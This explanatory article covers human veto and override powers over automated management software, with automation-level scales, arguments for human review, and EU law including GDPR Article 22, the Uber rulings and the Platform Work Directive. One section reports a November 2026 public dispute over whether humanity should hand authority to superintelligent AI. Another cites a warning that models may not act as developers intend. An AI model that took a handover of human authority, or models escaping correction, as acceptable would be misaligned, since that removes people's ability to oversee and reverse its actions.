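# The human veto over automated decisions in organisations, and how leaders see their role

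## What is a human veto over an automated decision?

A human veto over an automated decision is a person's power to stop or reverse a decision made by software, without necessarily choosing what happens instead. Companies use software for management tasks such as drawing up work schedules, setting prices, screening job applicants, tracking how fast people work and scoring their performance. A manager is often still allowed to block the result. Engineers described such arrangements for remote-controlled machines in the 1970s, long before anyone applied them to staff.

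A clothing shop with thirty employees might use a scheduling program that, every Thursday, forecasts the number of customers for the coming week, checks who is available and assigns the shifts. The store manager knows that two of the Saturday staff are not on speaking terms and that a large delivery is due on Tuesday, but neither fact is in the program's data. How much the manager can change the roster depends on what somebody decided when the company installed the program.

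If the program's roster is only advice, the manager writes the real one and can copy the draft, change it or discard it. Discarding the draft is not a veto, because the program hasn't made a decision.

Under prior approval, the program produces a finished roster but does not send it to the staff until the manager accepts it. Under veto by exception, the program sends the roster at six o'clock on Thursday evening unless the manager blocks it first. The screen and the button may look identical in both cases, but if the manager is ill that day, the staff get no roster under prior approval, whereas under veto by exception they get whatever the program drew up. The manager can block the roster under either arrangement and so holds a veto in the broad sense, though some writers use the word only for veto by exception.

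An override is a wider power than a veto because it lets a manager replace the program's decision, for example by taking Anna off the Saturday shift and putting Ben on it. With only a veto, the manager could reject the Saturday assignment but could not choose who works the shift. The difference is smaller if the program draws up a new roster after each rejection, since the manager can keep rejecting rosters until the program produces the one they want.

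In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks someone to review it after it has taken effect. For example, Anna is on the published roster for Saturday but has no childcare, so she asks someone to look at it again. That person may have the power to cancel the shift (a veto) or give it to somebody else (an override), but Anna may already have paid a babysitter.

### Ten levels of automation

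The best-known ordering of these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reviewed how people on the surface operate undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, when a computer does part of the work. They proposed ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. The table paraphrases the levels in the condensed form that later writers mostly use, beside what each would mean in the shop.

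| Level | What the computer does | The roster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager writes it by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The program lists every workable roster |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The program shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The program recommends one, and the manager writes and sends the final version |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It goes out when the manager presses "accept" |
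| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It goes out at six o'clock unless the manager blocks it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It goes out and the manager gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The manager can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The manager hears of it only when the program flags something |
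| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The manager has no part in it |

Prior approval ends at level 5, and the time-limited veto begins at level 6. How much control the veto gives depends heavily on the length of the time limit. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action; the later wording allows only a restricted time. A manager who has five minutes to look at the roster in the middle of the Thursday rush, rather than two days, formally has level 6 but in practice has something close to level 7.

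From level 7 upwards, nobody can stop the decision before it takes effect, and the scale doesn't separately cover reversing it later. Whether a late reversal helps depends on the decision. The shop can cancel a shift until it begins, but an applicant whom a program rejected in March may have taken another job by the time someone reverses the rejection in April.

An experimental robot arm at the same MIT laboratory had separate physical controls for the veto and the override. While the arm was carrying out a stored series of commands, the operator could veto them by pressing a STOP button, which stopped all movement until the operator signalled whether to go on. The operator could also override the commands by pulling the control stick and steering the arm by hand.

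A single number for the whole job doesn't show how much each part is automated. In 2000 Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed splitting the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the shop, a sensor over the door counts customers and the program forecasts next week's numbers from the count, both without human involvement. The program needs the manager's approval for its choice of roster, which is the only step that "Level 5" describes. After approval, it messages the staff by itself.

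The split also shows a weakness in the veto that the ten levels do not. A veto usually applies to the choice or to its execution, but the person who holds it judges the situation from information that the software has gathered and analysed. If the forecast leaves out a street festival on Saturday, the roster will look sensible compared with that forecast, and the manager will have a reason to block it only after hearing about the festival from somewhere else.

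Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has a more basic objection to the scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from human control to computer automation wrongly implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and he proposes two separate axes. Some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, do combine high automation with almost no human control, because a person has no time to step in and a veto would be useless. But a store manager has plenty of both when they set the program's rules (three people at the tills, nobody on two weekends running), let it work out the rest and can still block the result. Sheridan had misgivings too, and Shneiderman quotes his remark from 2000 that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". The criticism is fair when the scale is used to measure how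 much control a person has, but for a veto the scale matters as a list of the points at which a person can still stop something, and it works well for that.

More recent writers have adapted the idea of graded levels to generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, list twenty types of decision authority, ten with the AI system as decision-maker and ten with a human. When the AI is the decision-maker, they describe a person who must approve the decision as "in the loop", one who can veto it as "on the loop" and one who only observes it as "near the loop". In popular usage, "a human in the loop" can mean any of the three.

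In the other half of their scale, the roles are reversed and software can veto a person's decision. Shneiderman gives examples of machines that guard against excessive human control, such as ignition locks that test a driver's breath before the car will start, train controls that prevent excessive speed on curves, and jet engines whose reverse thrust engages only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. A scheduling program that rejects any roster with a late closing shift followed by an early opening one also holds this kind of veto, and a shop can have both kinds of veto at once.

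### Who holds the veto, and what happens when they use it

Several people or bodies could hold the veto in the example. The store manager, the most obvious choice, sees one roster at a time and knows the people on it. A human resources department sees the rosters of every branch and could block a pattern that no single manager would notice, such as a program that keeps giving part-timers the worst hours. An executive can suspend the program across the whole chain or change what it aims for. A board of directors will never look at a roster, but it can forbid a whole class of uses, such as any dismissal without a human decision. Holders higher up the organisation see fewer individual decisions, but each veto stops more decisions. At the top, the veto applies to the system as a whole, and somebody else has to notice that the system is going wrong.

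Whoever holds a veto has to know about it. Shneiderman's example is MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. The designers believed the system could not fail. The user manual did not describe it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual control.

When a person vetoes an automated decision, something has to replace it. There are three possibilities, and an organisation is better off choosing one before anyone uses the veto.

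After a veto, the old arrangement may stay in place. If the manager blocks the new roster, the shop reuses last week's; if an executive blocks a price rise, the price stays the same; if the head of human resources blocks a dismissal, the employee keeps the job. A new decision may also replace the blocked one. The program may produce a second roster, the manager may write one (which also requires the power to override), or the case may go to another person. Finally, there may be no decision at all, so the shop has no roster for next week and the staff do not know when to come in.

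A manager's willingness to use a veto probably depends heavily on what happens after it. Blocking a doubtful dismissal is easy, because the employee keeps working while people reconsider. Blocking Friday's roster on Thursday night, with no replacement ready, may do more harm than accepting a mediocre one. Two managers with the same formal power can therefore differ greatly in how freely they can use it, and the designer who chose the fallback determines much of that difference without seeing the individual decisions.

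Whatever the fallback, a veto lets a person block what a system does but not recover what it leaves out. Suppose a program sifts 400 job applications and passes ten to a manager, who has a veto. The manager can reject any of the ten but cannot use the veto to reconsider the other 390. That would require the power to override the program's selection, or an appeal by an applicant, who may not know that a program made the decision.

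### How common such systems are

Researchers call this kind of software algorithmic management, a term for programs that fully or partly automate tasks managers traditionally did themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has carried out the broadest measurement so far, surveying more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. The resulting policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across four European countries was 79% (France 81%, Germany and Spain 78% each, Italy 76%). In Japan it was 40%.

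The survey covered fifteen uses, the first of which is allocating work schedules, as in the shop. The others include assigning tasks and clients, tracking location or working speed, and rewarding and sanctioning performance. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of these uses. European firms were much more willing to let software instruct workers (69%) or monitor them (67%) than evaluate them (35%). Across all the countries, 23% of firms had tools to reward good work and 14% had tools to sanction poor work.

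These rates are high largely because the definition is broad, as the OECD notes. It includes simple software without AI, and even the collection of data about workers that no program then processes, so an electronic time clock would count. It also combines full and partial automation, so a firm at level 2 of the ten levels and a firm at level 10 both count as adopters. The rates therefore cannot show how often a program acts without a manager, or how often a manager can stop it. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a European study based on surveys of employees, treats digital monitoring separately and describes algorithmic management, including the automated allocation of tasks, as less prevalent though still significant.

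The OECD brief's closest evidence on who can veto an automated decision comes from a question about governance. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, software audits, consultation with workers, an ethics officer or board, or a complaint channel. Guidelines were the most common, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted their workers. None of these is a veto in itself. A complaint channel can start an appeal, and an ethics board may or may not have the power to stop a decision. Consistent with this, the managers' most common worry, raised by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong.

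In automated leadership, an AI system carries out leadership functions towards employees, such as setting their goals or giving them feedback. In *Hello! I'm Your Automated Leader*, Jünke, Wessels and Möller (2026) built and evaluated an agent that uses a language model to agree work targets with office employees, which their boss would normally do. Traditional organisations have so far made little use of such systems. For *Leading by Algorithm*, Juenke, Khosrawi-Rad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 German leaders and held focus groups with employees about what would make such a system acceptable. They derived thirteen design requirements from the answers, including "autonomous operation with human veto".

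## Why keep a person able to overrule the system?

A veto takes up a manager's time, and the manager may use it wrongly, so an organisation needs a reason to keep one. People usually give four. The manager may have information that the system lacks. Somebody has to answer for the decision. The organisation may owe the people affected a decision made by a person. And it may have to take power back from a system whose aims turn out to be wrong. These reasons call for different arrangements, and a veto that serves one can be useless for the others.

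### Correction: people know things the system does not

The simplest argument for a veto is that a person can know relevant facts that are missing from the system's data. For example, a store manager knows that two of the Saturday staff are not on speaking terms, which the scheduling program does not take into account, and can tell when that matters.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The check had flagged her in error, and this came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. As Huq points out, the argument for letting a person overrule the system holds even if the system is no worse than people on average. A system that makes fewer mistakes than any official can still make some that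 a person with one extra fact would catch, because a record is wrong or because the designers left out a factor that matters for only a few people.

The premise most likely to fail is that people can tell when they know better than the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of well-known accidents with automated systems, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, cooling water drained away and backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided that too much water was flowing and switched the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Misleading readings had led the operators to overrule an automatic system that was right. The store manager is better placed, because the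 manager knows about the quarrel from the shop floor and not from the program's screen.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has a more general objection. For tasks that either a person or a machine-learning tool can do, he reads the evidence as mostly favouring the tool. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over had a far lower hit rate. A human check on every decision might have spared Catherine Taylor but still left applicants as a group worse off. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would force agencies to improve the system.

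The shop chain should add a field for large deliveries to its rostering program, because a manager who quietly fixes the roster every Thursday lets head office leave the program as it is. The quarrel is harder to record, since nobody would want it on file and the two people may have made up before anyone enters it. The need for correction is a good reason for a veto when the missing facts are too private or short-lived to record, but not when nobody has bothered to record them. Field experiments can test whether managers' overrides improve results on balance.

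### Accountability: someone must answer for the decision

*The looming AI risk* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, quotes an IBM training manual from nearly fifty years ago. According to the manual, a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides accountability into responsibility for an action, an obligation to give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and exposure to a sanction, even if only criticism. A program may be able to produce reasons, but nobody can punish or shame it.

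In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what happens when no person can take over from a machine. He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it and can know how it will behave. By that standard, the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty design and the operator for misuse. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can predict what it will do, even in principle. Blaming them would be unjust, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or face harms for which no one is responsible.

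A veto seems to let a person take responsibility for a decision without having to predict the system, because they only have to judge the decision in front of them. If a head of human resources reads an employee's file, talks to the supervisor and lets a proposed dismissal stand, the dismissal is that person's act, however obscure the software that proposed it. The people who installed the software are responsible too, since, as Loi and Spielkamp note, delegating a task to a machine is still a human action.

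But many people with a veto are in no position to judge. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a human resources employee who rates applicants with software. Her managers strongly encourage her to use it for every post, give her little time and have not trained her in its limits, so she also uses it for jobs it does not suit. If asked for her reasons, she gives them truthfully, but they are not good enough. Loi and Spielkamp argue that blaming her does not achieve accountability, and that the rejected candidate has no claim to an explanation from the boss who set the conditions. They also doubt that machine learning is the root of the problem, because ordinary software in a large organisation causes it too. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) describe middle managers and officials in the same position, who keep the final responsibility but usually have no say in whether to use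 the system and must decide faster than before.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over it, while the technology appears faultless. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and primary control passed to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Yet neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

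Elish also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s because of a software error. Investigators had been at work for months by the time the accidents became public, and the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. This comparison is a problem for defenders of the veto, because an operator is easy to blame when there was a visible chance to prevent the accident, and a veto creates such a chance by design. Elish's evidence is a few famous cases and their press coverage, mostly American, so it shows that operators can be blamed this way but not how often they are.

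Some people in that position deserve blame. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, an algorithm flagged claims for procedures that were not on an approved list, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case and that one of them denied more than 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about twenty hours at that pace. The IMD writers rightly hold the doctors morally responsible, because reviewing claims was their regular job, whereas the Air France pilots had about four minutes of alarms. But Cigna is no less responsible, because it had built a process that depended on doctors not reading the files.

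A veto closes the responsibility gap that Matthias describes if the person holding it can understand the case, has time to examine it and can overrule the system without being punished, and if the people who chose the system remain accountable for that choice. Without those conditions, the veto's main effect is to determine in advance who will be blamed.

### Respect: a decision by someone who can understand and reply

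Suppose the scheduling program is given the power to dismiss staff and dismisses Anna, a Saturday employee, for good reasons. She may still object that nobody considered her. The argument is that dismissal is serious, and that treating her with respect means listening to her side and giving her reasons the decision-maker actually holds, which only another person can do. A decision made without this also lacks legitimacy, meaning that she has less reason to accept it as rightful.

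European data-protection law already contains a version of a right to a human decision. Huq notes that people design and train automated systems, so almost every machine decision involves humans at some stage. He concludes that the right must require human judgement after the system has dealt with the particular person, which is close to a veto or an appeal.

Huq then looks for a general justification for having a human decide and finds none. Dignity is too vague to help, since a 2011 survey found that the US Supreme Court used the word in five senses. A human decision is also not clearly more dignified, because an official in a mass system may judge people hastily, expose their failings in front of others or dislike them, while a machine is impersonal. The wish to understand a decision doesn't justify a human decider either. An untrained defendant finds a criminal court about as baffling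 as an algorithm, and a second program may give the clearest explanation of a program's output. Some people hope for mercy, but they have no right to it. That leaves a wish to deal with a human being, which Huq compares to an aesthetic preference and which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses his conclusion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

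There are two replies to Huq. First, he sets a higher standard than other rights have met. Shany (2023) finds that people have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support, which a right to a human decision might well attract. Second, Huq deliberately discusses only the state. A benefit claimant may see an official once, but Anna works for her manager every week. If the manager has no part in her dismissal, she will reasonably think that this reflects on their relationship.

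Huq also concedes that machines should not make decisions that call for ethical judgement. According to the IMD article, much of a middle manager's work involves such decisions. A manager who has to give an employee harsh feedback weighs the employee's need to hear the truth, their state of mind that day, the future of the relationship and the signal to the rest of the team. These considerations have no common scale, so the manager can't find the best answer by calculating which option scores highest. The manager also has a duty to take responsibility for the decision, to notice when a case is one the policy wasn't written to handle, and to speak up about what the system does to people.

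The claim about optimisation was strong against software that follows written rules, but it is weaker against language models, because nobody gives them a formula for harsh feedback and they can discuss all four considerations at length. The claim about duties holds up better because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who recommend algorithms because humans decide badly overlook them.

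An organisation can meet a formal requirement for a human decision without serving its purpose. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee reviews and signs each draft. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can check in five minutes that the reasons look plausible, but can hardly reach them independently in that time. If respect is the reason for keeping a person involved, a silent veto held by somebody Anna never meets does nothing for her. She needs to talk to someone with the power to change the result, either before the decision or in an appeal afterwards.

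### Reversibility: taking power back from a system with the wrong aims

Suppose the clothing chain sets its scheduling program to minimise wages per sale. Each roster looks reasonable, so no manager has grounds to block it. After a year, the experienced staff have left for jobs with steadier hours. The program had the wrong goal, but this became clear only after many rosters. Since designers cannot be sure of choosing the right goal at the start, the organisation should keep the power to suspend the system or change its goal.

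The power to overrule a system is more valuable when decisions are automated at scale. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the prejudice of individual decision-makers, from "wholesale bias", in which one system applies the same prejudice to everybody. An unfair program harms every branch of a store chain on the same day, rather than the one branch an unfair manager runs. More capable systems have not removed the doubt about whether a system will pursue the aims it was built for. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. The letter warned that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

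However, this argument supports giving somebody who sees the pattern the power to switch off the whole system, rather than giving the store manager a veto over each roster. What store managers observe still matters, because they are the first to see good people leave.

An off switch also loses its value if nobody can still do the work by hand. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, raises a related worry about courts, citing an Estonian team that was designing an AI agent to decide claims of up to €7,000, subject to appeal to a human judge. In companies, automation often removes the jobs of the people who could take over. The IMD article cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that many companies could cut half their middle-management posts before 2027. A firm that wants to be able to switch the system off has to keep some of those people and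 let them practise, which costs far more than installing the switch.

### The case against a veto

A veto makes treatment less consistent. A conventional scheduling program gives the same shifts to two employees with the same record and availability. If thirty store managers can overrule it, an employee's shifts also depend on which manager they have and how busy that manager was at the time.

Managers can also use a veto to favour their friends, or give attention only to people who know how to ask for it. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a pattern in which most people are subject to automation while elites deal with a human being. Her examples are legal services, where the well-off get human representation, and online content moderation, where a select few get human review. In a company, an executive's complaint about an automated appraisal may reach a person within the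 hour while a cleaner's waits in a queue.

Human review is also slow. Nevada hopes to save almost three hours per ruling, but that saving depends on the referee doing very little. A referee who checked each draft thoroughly would use up much of it. Huq uses the phrase "undue process" for safeguards that may do more harm than good to the people they are meant to help.

False reassurance is worse than any of these drawbacks, because an organisation can see and weigh the others. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns against treating human review as a cure. At Cigna, for example, a doctor's signature suggested a medical judgement that nobody had made. A nominal check can even become part of the standard for judging the machine. Elish points out that under American certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives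 the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Similarly, a company that counts on its managers to catch errors has less reason to test the software.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about a much bigger handover. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported a view said to be common inside Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. According to her sources, some employees there believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They reasoned that if AI proves better than people at averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong,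 for people to keep control. Supporters of this view compare it with driving, which they think people should largely give up once the statistics favour self-driving cars. This is a larger-scale version of the objection to the correction argument, which holds that a human veto can only do harm if people no longer know anything useful that the system does not.

Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might come to lead research groups and give humans orders.

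Executives at rival companies supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that it was extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though only some welcomed it.

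Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His argument rests on legitimacy, and it holds even if people make worse decisions than AI. Axios stood by its report.

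Amodei also distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In his view, the Axios report had blurred the two. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks more autonomy in such tasks is often desirable and will save lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some deployments to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Amodei and Altman disagree less than their tone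 suggests, since both reject government by AI and both run companies that automate more work every month.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was thinking mainly of AI that builds its own successors without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is the reversibility argument, but it usefully adds that someone must be able to notice the fault.

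Management falls between Amodei's two categories, governing and completing a task. Driving a car, designing a drug and writing software give a system no authority over anyone. A company can also automate drawing up a roster or dismissing an employee from beginning to end, but these are ways of governing the people who work there, who usually did not elect whoever chose the software. Amodei's remark about AI-led research groups describes this kind of case. If legitimacy is the reason for keeping humans in charge of a society, employees can ask why it should not matter at work, and his distinction does not resolve that question.

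## When does the law require that a person can overrule the system?

The law gives people some right to a human decision at work, but only for certain decisions. In Europe the right is strongest when software would dismiss someone or cut off their income, and it is weak or absent for an ordinary roster. These rights belong to the person affected, so they don't give managers a veto that their employer hasn't offered.

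### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies directly in every member state. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice this is a ban, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a company can break the rule even if the person affected never invokes it.

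The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. If the scheduling program proposes to dismiss Anna, the shop normally needs someone to consider her case before she is dismissed. Under an exception, someone may consider it only after she complains.

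Not every decision at work is significant enough for Article 22, but dismissal clearly is. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that a Dutch court held in 2021 that drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company, were significantly affected when its software deducted money for rides it classed as invalid, so a program that docks pay is likely to qualify. It is less clear whether roster changes do. Moving a worker's shift from Tuesday to Wednesday hardly affects them as much as a change in their legal position would, but halving their hours might.

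Because of the word "solely", a company could also try to escape the ban by having someone click "accept". European data-protection authorities ruled this out in their guidelines. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that human involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

An unused veto carries little weight under Article 22 unless its holder actually considered the case. This is a problem for a veto by exception. Suppose Anna's dismissal takes effect at six o'clock unless the manager blocks it, and the manager never opens the file. The manager could have stopped the dismissal, but nobody took part in deciding it, so it probably still counts as solely automated.

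### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but would not reveal how it had weighted her data, because it regarded the method as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

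In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit agency's scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If Article 22 did not apply to the agency, applicants could be left without an explanation. The agency would not owe them one because it had not made the decision, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

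The same reasoning could apply to recruitment. If an outside firm scores job applicants and a shop chain rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the score may already count as the decision, even though the chain's recruiter can formally overrule it. The ruling applies less clearly when one employer owns the software and employs the manager, because the CJEU was concerned with a gap in legal protection between separate companies.

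The CJEU did not set a percentage of cases above which following a score counts as relying on it too strongly. A recruiter who follows the score in 98% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have read every file and agreed with the score.

### Token review: the Uber and Ola judgments

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that London drivers had brought against Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, decisions that Uber said people had made. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final step, which on paper was prior approval. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts besides the software's findings.

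The appeal court did not accept that there had been real human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Fountain Court, a set of London barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted the reviews. The fourth driver had attended a personal interview before losing the account, so the appeal court found real human intervention plausible in that case.

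Uber lost largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. Under the judgment, a conversation with the worker is the best evidence of a human decision, and a company that cannot describe its own review is in a weak position. The judgment does not rule out that two people reading a file could still be enough.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. It ordered the companies to tell most of the drivers the main factors and their rough weights, and it did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. The driver who got the interview did not win this information, because the interview meant that a human had taken part in the decision. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and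 prefers the Austrian regulator's view that the right extends to such cases. The objection is a good one, since a worker who wants to challenge a manager's decision needs to know what information the manager got from the software.

The dispute continued for the other drivers, too, after they won. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling in October 2023, which found that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000.

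In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 judgment, by contrast, concerned reviewers whose contribution Uber could not demonstrate.

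Uber disputes the fine and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has ended the violations and appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

Another Dutch case could extend Article 22 beyond dismissal. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues in a collective claim that Uber also breaks the ban when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. If the claim succeeds, companies will have to justify automating routine management decisions as well as the most serious ones. Nobody could review each ride before a driver accepts it, so Uber would have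 to rely on one of the exceptions or change its system.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) has the most explicit rules on overruling software at work. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, but not someone employed in an ordinary shop. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The directive's rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees.

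Under Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception to this rule for consent or for the needs of a contract. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. The overseers need the competence, training and authority for their role, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for carrying it out, which matters because an employer may resent someone who blocks a profitable system's decisions.

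Article 11 also lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision that software made or supported. They can ask the platform to review important decisions, and it then has two weeks to reply. Because the article covers decisions that software only supported, it closes the gap that left the interviewed Uber driver without an explanation.

Evidence from outside the EU gives some support to requiring a human decision on suspensions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers who are cleared later have already lost the income from the time they were deactivated. However, the figures are workers' own reports to an organisation that campaigns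 on the issue, and the survey does not show how many of the mistakes a human would have avoided.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of it, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

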